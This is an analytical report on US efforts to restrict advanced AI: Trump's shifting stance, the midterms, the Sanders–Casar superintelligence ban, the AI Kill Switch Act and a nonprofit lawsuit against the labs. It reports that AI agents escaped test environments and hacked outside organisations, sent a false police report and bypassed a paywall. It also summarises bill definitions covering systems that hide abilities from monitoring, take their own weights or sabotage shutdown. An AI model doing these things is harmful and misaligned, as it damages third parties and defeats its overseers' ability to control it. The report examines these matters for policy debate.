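Trump's tone changed considerably that autumn. On 14 September he called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press story *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). By the end of the month he had met AI executives, including Zuckerberg, at the White House. On 4 October he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner story *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

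In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they didn't put the country far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on 19 November, three days before Wang's essay, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). He also said AI had "bad elements" that needed careful handling.

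In two months, Trump had gone from denying the danger to saying that someone should manage it. That was a real change, but his policy changed much less. He would accept guardrails only if they barely weakened the US position against China and did not amount to robust regulation. Such guardrails might include testing, monitoring or an emergency shutdown rule, but clearly not a pause on advanced AI. Trump would have to change his mind a great deal to sign Ansari's ban.

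### What the midterms change

The Democrats won both chambers on 3 November and take control in January 2027. Until then, Republican leaders decide which bills reach the floor. Unpassed bills expire when a Congress ends, so the sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act will have to reintroduce it. Neither chamber's version had left committee when Faisal wrote.

From January, Democratic leaders can schedule votes without Johnson's consent. But most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so a united Republican minority could probably block them unless the majority changed that rule. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two thirds of the members voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. A party with 240 House seats would need 50 Republicans to join it.

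The result therefore gives the Democrats control of the agenda but not of what becomes law. They could hold a vote on a pause to put Republicans on record, knowing that Trump would veto it, or they could look for a bill he would sign. They could offer to pre-empt state AI laws in exchange, since the administration wants that and can't get it from this Congress without Democratic votes. Ansari's allies might think that too much to give up, because the state laws are among the few AI rules that already exist.

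Scott Wiener may become central to that bargain. As a California state senator, he wrote a bill on catastrophic AI risks, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, and a later one requiring transparency from frontier labs, which Newsom signed. He is now taking over Nancy Pelosi's seat in the House. Lotz (2026), in *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*, reports that on 3 December Wiener asked for action within the first 100 days of the new Congress, or by about mid-April. "We are running out of time," he said, and he ruled out taking a year or two to think.

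Wiener wants to block recursive self-improvement until strong guardrails exist, and he acknowledged that this might mean never. He would also limit the computing power that labs put into research, development and training, and steer the rest towards consumer products and safety research. This is close to what Zuckerberg proposed in August, but Wiener would write the limit into law and create what he calls "a real regulator" to enforce it. His limit also covers training, which Meta could count as product development under its own promise.

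Sanders made the broader case in a Senate speech in early December, again calling for both a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026). He had asked for both in September, when he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill that would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

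Other Democrats have begun to focus more narrowly on self-improving AI. In September, *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reported that Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to forbid it until federal safeguards exist. Even John Hickenlooper, a newly re-elected Colorado senator who wants to race China, doubted that AI needs "unlimited" self-improvement. *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he compared regulating frontier models to regulating nuclear weapons and airplanes.

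The narrower target has some advantages. Self-improvement is something labs do, so a regulator could in principle look for it, whereas superintelligence doesn't exist yet and people disagree about how to recognise it. Wang's essay also supports this target more directly than a general pause. But "unlimited" and "until safeguards exist" can be interpreted in very different ways. Hickenlooper could accept rules that let models do most of the research under supervision, but Wiener probably couldn't.

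### How many more warnings?

Ansari's question was rhetorical. She presumably thinks that Congress has already had enough warnings and should be embarrassed. The record of 2026 gives little support for the literal reading of her question, that lawmakers are waiting for more insiders to come forward.

Reps. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, lead the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have NIST, the federal standards agency, track how far AI is contributing to its own development. Whitesides's office says the bill responds directly to *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed in July by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, co-founders and chief scientists. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated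 AI development.

The warnings had a bipartisan effect, but 1,300 signatures led only to a proposal to measure the problem, and Wang adds one more name. His position at Meta may make him harder to ignore, but it's difficult to see why he would persuade anyone the heads of other labs had not.

Some lawmakers don't believe the warnings. More extreme predictions won't persuade the senior Democrat who had told Solender that Coxon was wrong, and might make this member more sceptical. Yet this sceptic wanted better information and supported a select committee, saying it would be a waste for their own staff to learn all about AI when the panel "could do that work for me".

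In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) reject the premise that new law is needed, asking why anyone should panic when the government could use laws it already has. They also suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a slowdown less for safety than because they are burning through investors' money. If so, Congress would learn more about these companies' finances than about the danger from their further testimony. The financial explanation is less persuasive for Meta, which makes its own money and whose chief executive opposes a coordinated slowdown. Existing law may well cover fraud or negligence, but laws written for other purposes probably don't give anyone a clear power to stop a lab from letting its models design their successors.

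Johnson's control of the agenda explains more. He could decline to hold a vote no matter how many warnings he heard, and the warnings did not answer his concern about China, because they gave him no assurance that Chinese labs would stop too. Only an agreement with China, or good evidence that the American lead could survive a pause, would meet his objection. Ansari's September letter to Trump addressed that objection better than her November question did.

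Congress lacks testimony about the incidents in which AI models broke into outside organisations' systems. Casar and other House Democrats asked Johnson for hearings after those incidents. In a letter published by Casar's office, they wrote that Anthropic's models left the test environment to hack another entity three times and that the company failed to notice for months. Irregular, an AI security company, disputed this account. It told Reuters that the Anthropic incidents and one at Meta resulted from a wrongly configured test environment, so the models had not escaped from a secure one. The Next Web points out that the companies disclosed all the incidents themselves and that no regulator caught any of them.

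Logs and sworn answers might settle a dispute like that in a way a warning can't. At a hearing in early December, Nvidia head Jensen Huang acknowledged under questioning that smugglers had taken the company's powerful AI chips to China, according to a report linked from the Associated Press page *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026). His answer gave senators a fact they could act on, rather than an opinion about the future like the one in Wang's essay.

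In the short run, the midterms matter most for congressional investigations, which don't need the president's signature. From January, Democratic committee chairs can call hearings and, if their committees' rules allow it, subpoena documents. A committee could ask Wang what share of Meta's computing power goes to self-improvement, how much of the company's AI research its models already do, and what would make him stop. Companies would resist giving up trade secrets, and enforcing a subpoena can take months, a long delay if Wang is right about the coming year.

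## How the bills before Congress would restrict AI

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Ansari wants Congress to pass, would permanently ban superintelligence and any system with traits that might lead to it. It would also freeze work on the most advanced AI systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is ready to regulate them. Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on 23 September, two months before Wang's essay, but parts of it closely match Wang's worries.

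### What the ban covers

Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill would count a system as superintelligence if it outperforms human thinking in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and bring about humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

The first definition is looser than the usual one, which requires AI to exceed the best humans in practically every intellectual field. "Most" could mean slightly more than half. Whether a model meets the definition also depends on which humans it is compared with. Today's best models arguably already pass if the comparison is with an average adult, who can't prove research-level theorems or find flaws in an operating system. They probably don't if it is with the leading expert in each field. A prosecutor would argue for the first comparison and a lab for the second, and a court would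 have to decide.

The sponsors seem to have narrowed this definition slightly before they introduced the bill. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance, whereas reports on the introduced bill mention only exceeding it. The change probably matters little, because AI abilities are so uneven that a system equal to people on average would be far ahead of them in many fields.

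The second definition concerns what a system could do, regardless of what its owner intends. Nobody can safely run a full test of whether an AI could disempower humanity, so a regulator would have to infer the answer from narrower tests of hacking, planning and persuasion.

The bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, because a ban that took effect only once someone had built superintelligence would come too late. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six such traits, any one of which is enough. They include the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*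 (2026) also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with such a trait, even for use inside a company. Covering internal use matters because a law that regulated only releases would not have covered the model behind the Riemann proof, which Anthropic had not released.

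Some of the traits are very broad, at least as the press describes them. For example, almost any chatbot has the capacity to deceive humans, because it can bluff at poker if a user asks it to. The sponsors presumably mean something more serious, such as a model that misleads the people supervising it, but a criminal law needs to spell that out.

### The freeze and its threshold

The freeze depends on training compute, the number of operations used to train a system. Stan reports, based on the sponsors' section-by-section summary, that an advanced AI system is one trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. Lawmakers like this measure because a lab knows it roughly before training starts, when it has to reserve the chips, whereas dangerous abilities may show up only afterwards.

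The usual estimate is

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more.

| Example | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Position relative to 10²⁵ |
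|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized model | 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10²⁴ | 10% below |
| Large model | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Nearly four times the threshold |
| Sparse model with 1 trillion parameters in total | 50 billion | 15 trillion | 4.5 × 10²⁴ | Less than half the threshold |

The second row has the dimensions of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. The threshold would cover this model even though it is more than two years old and far less capable than today's best models. The third row shows that a very large model can still fall below the threshold if it is sparse, because a sparse model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and only those count towards the operations.

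Efficiency gains are a bigger problem. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to a quarter, a lab can match the 405-billion-parameter model with 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. If the law kept the same threshold as methods improved, models below it would become more and more capable.

The formula also best describes pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training, which then turns the model into an assistant or an agent, can add a great deal of ability with much less compute. A lab can also train a small model on a large model's answers, or, without any more training, let a finished model work on a problem for longer. The law could address some of these methods by counting all the training that went into a model, including the training of any earlier model it started from, but this would not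 cover longer working time.

A second Senate bill, S. 2938, sets a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to the legislative site Congress Docket, and lets the energy secretary write a different definition if Congress approves it. The threshold in Wiener's vetoed California bill included both 10²⁶ operations and a training cost of more than $100 million. All three models in the table would fall below 10²⁶ operations.

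A compute threshold is a reasonable way to decide which companies must deal with a regulator, but a poor measure of danger. The precursor traits partly make up for this because they apply to models of any size. Pachocki's proposal to compare models by perplexity is another attempt to measure what models have learned instead of the resources used to train them.

### The department that would end the freeze

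Stan reports that the freeze would start at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call adds that companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. A new board would give the department scientific and technical advice.

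This gives the executive branch a lot of power over how long the freeze lasts. Failing to fill the posts would prolong it, which could happen unintentionally because few government departments are ever fully staffed. A president who wanted to end the freeze could fill the posts quickly and publish weak rules. The ban on superintelligence would remain in either case, but the department would have to notice when a lab was close to breaking it.

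Violators could face up to 20 years in prison "in some cases", according to the Associated Press story *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). *Reason* objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, recklessness generally means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway. That could put engineers in a hard position, because they may not know which traits a model has until they have trained it. But a law that punished only intentional violations would give labs a reason to avoid testing their models. A company could train a model, never check whether it can automate research, and truthfully say it didn't mean to build a banned system.

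### Would the bill outlaw the AI people use now?

Reason's main objection is that the bill would ban systems the frontier labs already have. The magazine cites the sponsors, who said when they introduced the bill that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of precursor traits, so the bill would ban some existing systems if the sponsors have described them correctly.

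The labs could reply that their models automate only parts of AI research, a reading of "automate" that would probably keep many coding assistants legal. That argument would help them less with the other half of the phrase, "greatly accelerate". Reason cites an estimate published in early November by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI's use in research accounted for most of the acceleration. Most people would say that doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating it, though lawyers could dispute that.

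Casar had partly answered this objection in September. He told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and said he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". He also rejected relying on voluntary commitments based on each company's own tolerance for risk, which he said "is not how this works in any other industry". His remarks are a fair answer to anyone who claims the bill would end AI, but they don't address Reason's narrower point, because the models most likely to help with medical research are also the most likely to have a banned trait.

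The sponsors could accept the point, since they cited these abilities as reasons for the bill and think the labs have already gone too far. They would then need to say what happens to existing models, because a ban on possession covers those as well as future ones. Without a transition period or an exemption for safety research, a lab might have to delete the models that researchers most need to study.

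Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, opposed making the ban both permanent and unilateral. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), written the day the sponsors first announced their plan, he said that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for several years, and that the country certainly needs an AI agency. His position is close to supporting the freeze and the department without the rest of the bill. However, a later Congress can repeal a permanent ban set by statute.

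### Foreign labs and downloadable models

Congress can't directly stop a lab in another country. The bill would have the AI department work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, gives the aim as preventing its development "anywhere in the world". Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, had objected to a mandatory domestic pause without such an agreement.

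Trump would have to negotiate an international agreement, but in the week the sponsors introduced the bill, he told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported in September that a British bill also sought a ban, but a British law would do little about China, the concern that dominates the debate in Washington. In the week of Trump's speech, Khanna asked for a more modest agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

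The ban on possession would be harder to enforce for open-weight models. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download a model and run it without the developer's help. The ban would in principle apply to every American who had a copy of a model with a precursor trait. If a foreign lab published such a model, its American users would be breaking the law while the lab stayed out of prosecutors' reach. The government could pursue large companies that hosted the model, but it could hardly find every private copy.

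### Casar's narrower ban

Casar has since suggested starting with a narrower bill. In early November, about two weeks before Wang's essay, he posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement. In a podcast interview released on 11 November, he called a "skinny bill" on RSI an important priority for the new Congress and thought it might even win Republican support. He said "we cannot just allow RSI to go unabated" and described a ban that would last until people had better control of the situation.

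When asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the larger Act. Reason found that the Act uses "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it. The closest substitute for a definition is the first precursor trait, automating or greatly accelerating AI research, so Reason's objection would also apply to the narrower bill.

A workable definition would have to distinguish between a model that suggests code for a researcher to check, one that runs experiments a researcher designed, one that chooses the experiments itself, and one that trains its own successor without anyone's approval. A ban on greatly accelerating research might cover all four. A ban on training successors without human approval would cover only the last, and a lab could comply by having an engineer approve the training without reviewing it. A useful rule would probably fall between these two, such as requiring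 people to understand and approve each major change to a new model. That rule would slow labs down more as their models' work became harder to follow, which is when Wang expects trouble.

To enforce the restrictions, inspectors would need lab records showing who or what designed each experiment, as well as how many chips it used. Khanna had similar plans in September, although Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) describes a temporary ban as one part of comprehensive legislation. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* also treats automated AI research as an urgent danger, but recommends a joint committee of both chambers to get Congress to act.

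Of the three proposals, Casar's narrower ban best fits Wang's worry about unconstrained self-improvement. It would do less to address his worry about the finished system, because human researchers could still build it, though presumably more slowly. The full Act addresses both worries, at least as written.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a much milder bill in July. It would let labs build what they like, provided they can turn it off. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026) would require companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down altogether. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law and update them every year.

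The Kill Switch Act covers AI that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. If a rented chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million, and $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵. On those assumptions, the 405-billion-parameter model would fall under the Sanders–Casar freeze but not under the Kill Switch Act. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million will buy more operations, so a model of a given size may no longer be covered. The department could adjust for this in its yearly update.

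To be covered, a company must also offer the technology to others through a hosted service or something similar and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The text can be read as applying these conditions to each system separately or to the company as a whole. Under the first reading, a model that a lab keeps to itself is exempt because it has no customers or revenue. Under the second, a lab that earns enough from its public models must be able to shut down its private ones too. Private models matter most for Wang's worry about self-improvement, so the first reading would leave a gap.

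The government could order a company to act once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. These incidents include unintended behaviour by an AI that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. They also include cases in which no one dies but a system hides its abilities or actions from monitoring, obtains its own parameters without permission, or otherwise pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down also counts.

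The homeland security secretary would decide, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and the response would have to be proportionate. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, though this would not suspend the order, and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. For a company that barely met the revenue test, 25 days of the higher fine would equal its entire $500 million in revenue. For Meta, a full year of it would come to $7.3 billion, about 5% of the top of its forecast for infrastructure spending this year, so a company that size might decide to pay the fines and defy the order if it believed it was about to win the race to superintelligence.

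The bill from Reps. Lieu and Moran allows emergency orders only after something has gone wrong. The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), makes this power sound broader by describing orders against a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". A credible risk of an incident matters only in the bill's rules on what companies must be able to do, which may include slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or switching to an earlier version.

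The case for these intermediate steps comes from June 12, when the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline. The government thought the models' guardrails could not prevent catastrophic cyber incidents. Lieu argues that Washington had to improvise with a trade law that offered nothing between inaction and a shutdown "felt around the world". The episode shows that the government can already take a model offline in some circumstances, but a clearer procedure would be better for companies and for customers who depend on the models.

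The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", since researchers need to provoke bad behaviour to study it. This exclusion could be hard to apply when a test goes wrong. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and if a model breaks out of a test and into another organisation's computers, the environment was evidently not controlled. A company could still argue that the whole episode was part of "other structured testing". The recent break-ins by AI models would raise this dispute.

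The bill is hard to apply to open-weight models because a developer that can turn off its own service still can't stop a downloaded copy on someone else's machine. When the department updated the definitions, it would have to consider how companies make their models' parameters available, but the bill doesn't specify what it should conclude. The bill exempts anyone who offers a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

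The Kill Switch Act addresses Wang's concern about control more than his concern about the pace of research. It would be useful against a system that misbehaves visibly and can't resist, which may describe most accidents in the next few years. It would be much less useful against a system a thousand times more capable than the people supervising it. Officials would first have to notice that the system was hiding something, and if it sabotaged the shutdown, the bill provides no remedy stronger than a shutdown order.

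## Campaign groups and their lawsuit to halt development

Ten days before Wang published his essay, four American nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Meta and four other AI developers from building systems more capable than those they already had. A judge can grant such an order without a vote in Congress or Trump's signature, which makes a lawsuit attractive to campaigners who expect neither soon.

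Giella's list of reactions to the essay includes politicians, commentators and Elon Musk, but no campaign group. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026), published the day after the essay, led with Representative Ansari's question to Congress. The main campaigns had settled on their demands months or years earlier, so Wang's essay mainly gave them new testimony to cite.

### What the campaigners want

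In early 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on advanced AI research. The call had no impact on the industry's pace, according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. In October 2025, the institute instead called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in" (Euronews, 2025). Signatories included Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former national security adviser Susan Rice and Prince Harry.

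Unlike a six-month pause, which ends on a set date regardless of what anyone has learned, the prohibition would last until scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public gave its "buy-in". The public could therefore keep it in place after scientists were satisfied. It isn't clear who would decide whether the conditions had been met. "Buy-in" could mean a poll, an election or a referendum, and scientists who disagree about whether superintelligence is possible will struggle to agree that it is safe. Only governments could impose such a rule on every lab, and they would probably need a treaty to keep the work from moving abroad.

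On its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, another campaign group, ControlAI, also calls for a prohibition to prevent a risk of extinction "on par with nuclear war". Its headline demand has no end date or condition, so it is closer to the permanent ban in the Sanders–Casar bill.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down. In July it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A date is much easier to check than a scientific consensus, but the delay could end before anyone has solved the safety problems. The group comes close to treating superintelligence as inevitable, which Wang calls lazy thinking, yet it asks for far more restraint than he does.

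*Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement by lab employees, asks for less than any of these. It asks only for the tools for a slowdown "if it ever becomes necessary", as Fortune (2026) puts it. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories explicitly acknowledged that no lab could realistically slow down alone. Zuckerberg argued the opposite in September, saying that every lab could set a safe pace by itself.

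Others want regulation without a halt. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, argues that the suit strengthens the case for mandatory independent audits, accountability for developers and stricter controls on AI agents, whatever the court decides. Governments would have to pass these rules and enforce them indefinitely. Labs could keep building more capable models as long as they complied.

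| Proposal | Demand | Who would have to act | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Prohibition on superintelligence | Governments, probably by treaty (inferred) | Scientific consensus on safety and control, plus public buy-in |
| ControlAI | Prohibition on superintelligence | Governments (inferred) | Nothing in the headline demand |
| AI Futures Project | Delay of superintelligence | Governments and labs (inferred) | The year 2040 |
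| *Pacing the Frontier* | Tools for a possible slowdown | The US government, with other countries | No halt to end yet |
| The nonprofits' lawsuit | Freeze at the capability of 12 November 2026 | A California judge | A later order from that court or an appeals court |

Slogans can easily obscure these differences. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after Sanders and Bannon called for stronger oversight in September, according to Stan's *Hit the brakes* (2026). Stronger oversight could let training continue with an inspector in every lab, whereas a pause would stop it. Campaigners who want a halt also tend to be unhappy with a slowdown. When Amodei proposed legislation to slow advanced AI, safety experts warned that it would still allow dangerous progress, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

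### The insider as a witness

Campaigners often quote AI executives because people rarely say false things that damage their own business. An audience may suspect an agenda when an activist says a product could kill everyone, but that suspicion seems to make less sense when the person selling it says so.

ControlAI makes a more careful version of this argument. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), published in August, starts from OpenAI's announcement that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its models, the most dangerous rating in its safety framework. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had dismantled the team that assessed whether a model had reached such a threshold. Readers can find this troubling without believing any forecast about extinction, because OpenAI set the standard itself.

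One objection to these warnings is that the people making them keep building advanced AI. The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, while still Meta's chief AI scientist, criticised Amodei for warning about the technology while developing it. Wang is now doing both at Meta. Shultz (2026) made a broader version of this complaint in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down*, two days after Coxon's resignation.

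An executive who warns about a technology and keeps building it may be sincere, since he may think that stopping alone would only hand the lead to a less careful rival. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Pachocki calls racing at all costs "absurd" once one takes the stakes seriously, though he remains chief scientist of a company in the race. But this explanation also lets an executive warn of the danger without giving anything up.

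Warnings can also be good for business. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) criticizes today's tech "prophets" for presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. Wang clearly rejects the claim that superintelligence is inevitable, though his reply to Favreau comes closer to the second claim.

The warnings deserve different weight. Coxon lost his job and his equity over his warning. OpenAI's statement about cyber capabilities is specific enough for outsiders to test. Wang lost nothing obvious by publishing his essay, and nobody can check its prediction yet, so it is weaker evidence that the danger is real. But it is better evidence of what someone in charge of a frontier lab believes, which may matter more in a lawsuit.

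### The suit of 12 November

The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are seven entities belonging to Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, is the first lawyer listed on Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

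The plaintiffs first allege that in July hundreds of AI agents escaped a protected environment at OpenAI, reached the open internet and hacked into another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. They also allege that other agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach vote data in Georgia. The news reports they cite for the last four incidents attribute them to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. For Meta, the opening pages therefore rely more on general industry conduct and Zuckerberg's statements.

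The plaintiffs then quote the executives. Altman said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", adding that there would be great companies in the meantime. Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. Musk spoke of "civilization destruction", and Google DeepMind published a paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". The plaintiffs comment, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

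The quotations vary in strength as evidence. Altman's is eleven years old and sounds at least partly like a joke. Amodei's is a real estimate, but "really, really badly" could cover many outcomes short of extinction. The most useful one for the plaintiffs is probably from the papers Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Anthropic warned investors that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be too great for the entire insurance industry to underwrite. A company has little reason to boast in such a document, and investors can sue if it leaves out an important risk. But lawyers include even remote risks in these filings, so the sentence doesn't show that Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is likely.

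### How a law on unfair business applies to superintelligence

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Because it covers "unlawful" practices, a company that breaks almost any other law in the course of business breaks this one too. "Unfair" also covers conduct that no specific law forbids, although California courts have not settled on one test for it. A private plaintiff can win an order to stop the practice or to return money, but not damages. A judge decides the case without a jury.

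Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), from a small site that covers AI incidents, lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement
- developing superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches people across most fields)
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
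- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The hacking claim is the strongest, since breaking into computers is already illegal. The companies can still argue that computer-crime laws generally punish people who act knowingly, and that nobody at the lab knew what the agent was doing. The first two claims are much weaker. No statute forbids self-improvement or superintelligence, which is why Sanders and Casar want to pass one.

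The plaintiffs try to fill this gap with public nuisance law. In California, a nuisance includes anything that harms health or obstructs the free use of property, and it is public when it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems. These accusations closely follow the legal definition. Nuisance law is useful to the plaintiffs because a court can act against a danger before the worst has happened. A judge may still hesitate to treat research inside a data centre as a nuisance, especially if the harm depends on a system that doesn't exist yet.

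### The order they want

News reports differ in how precisely they describe the request. Swenson writes that the plaintiffs want to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, and the Reuters story in Tuoi Tre News, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026), refers to further development of "the most advanced AI models". EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) is the most precise and describes two orders. One would bar the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than any they had on the day of filing. The other would bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research towards more capable systems.

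On that account, the first order would leave the companies free to sell their existing models, make them cheaper or build smaller ones. But a judge would need some way to tell whether a new model is "more capable". If it writes better code but gives worse medical advice, it is unclear from the order alone whether it counts. And if "their" most capable systems means each company's own, the order would freeze the technology and also stop labs that were behind on 12 November from catching up.

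The second order resembles Casar's proposed ban on self-improvement and addresses Wang's first claim about control almost exactly. It has the same weakness as the ban, because a lab could get around the word "autonomously" by putting an engineer's name on every experiment.

Both orders would bind only the defendants. Chinese labs could continue, and so could an American start-up that hired the defendants' researchers.

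### Obstacles

Since 2004, private plaintiffs suing under California's Unfair Competition Law have had to show that the practice they challenge cost them money or property. The nonprofits say they diverted resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from AI. This argument has support in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which the state's supreme court accepted that an organisation can meet the test by spending staff time on a threat to its mission, as long as it didn't spend that time on the lawsuit itself. The companies may argue that the Alliance for Secure AI exists to address AI risks, so it diverted nothing. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, which says it shifted resources away from other work, may be in a stronger position. California's attorney general can sue under the same law without showing any such loss, and the state has its own suit against OpenAI.

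A harder problem is that the plaintiffs want an order that goes further than what they can prove now. Hetzscholdt finds credible their evidence of AI systems getting around safety controls, but considers their claims about existential threats speculative. A judge who agreed might order better containment, outside testing or prompt reporting of incidents, which fit the proven harm. A freeze on all more capable models makes sense mainly if the judge also accepts the forecast of existential threats. For this reason, Florida's request in its own case against OpenAI is easier to grant. According to Bot Mutiny, which cites Reuters, Florida asked a judge in September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November.

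California judges can also decline to apply this law when a case would require them to set complicated economic policy that belongs to the legislature or a regulator. Deciding how capable AI may become is a very clear example of such policy. The plaintiffs' best reply is that no legislature or regulator has decided it. The defendants could point to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed on 29 September. It asks companies to commission outside safety checks, but according to EconoTimes it has no mandatory timeline or sanction.

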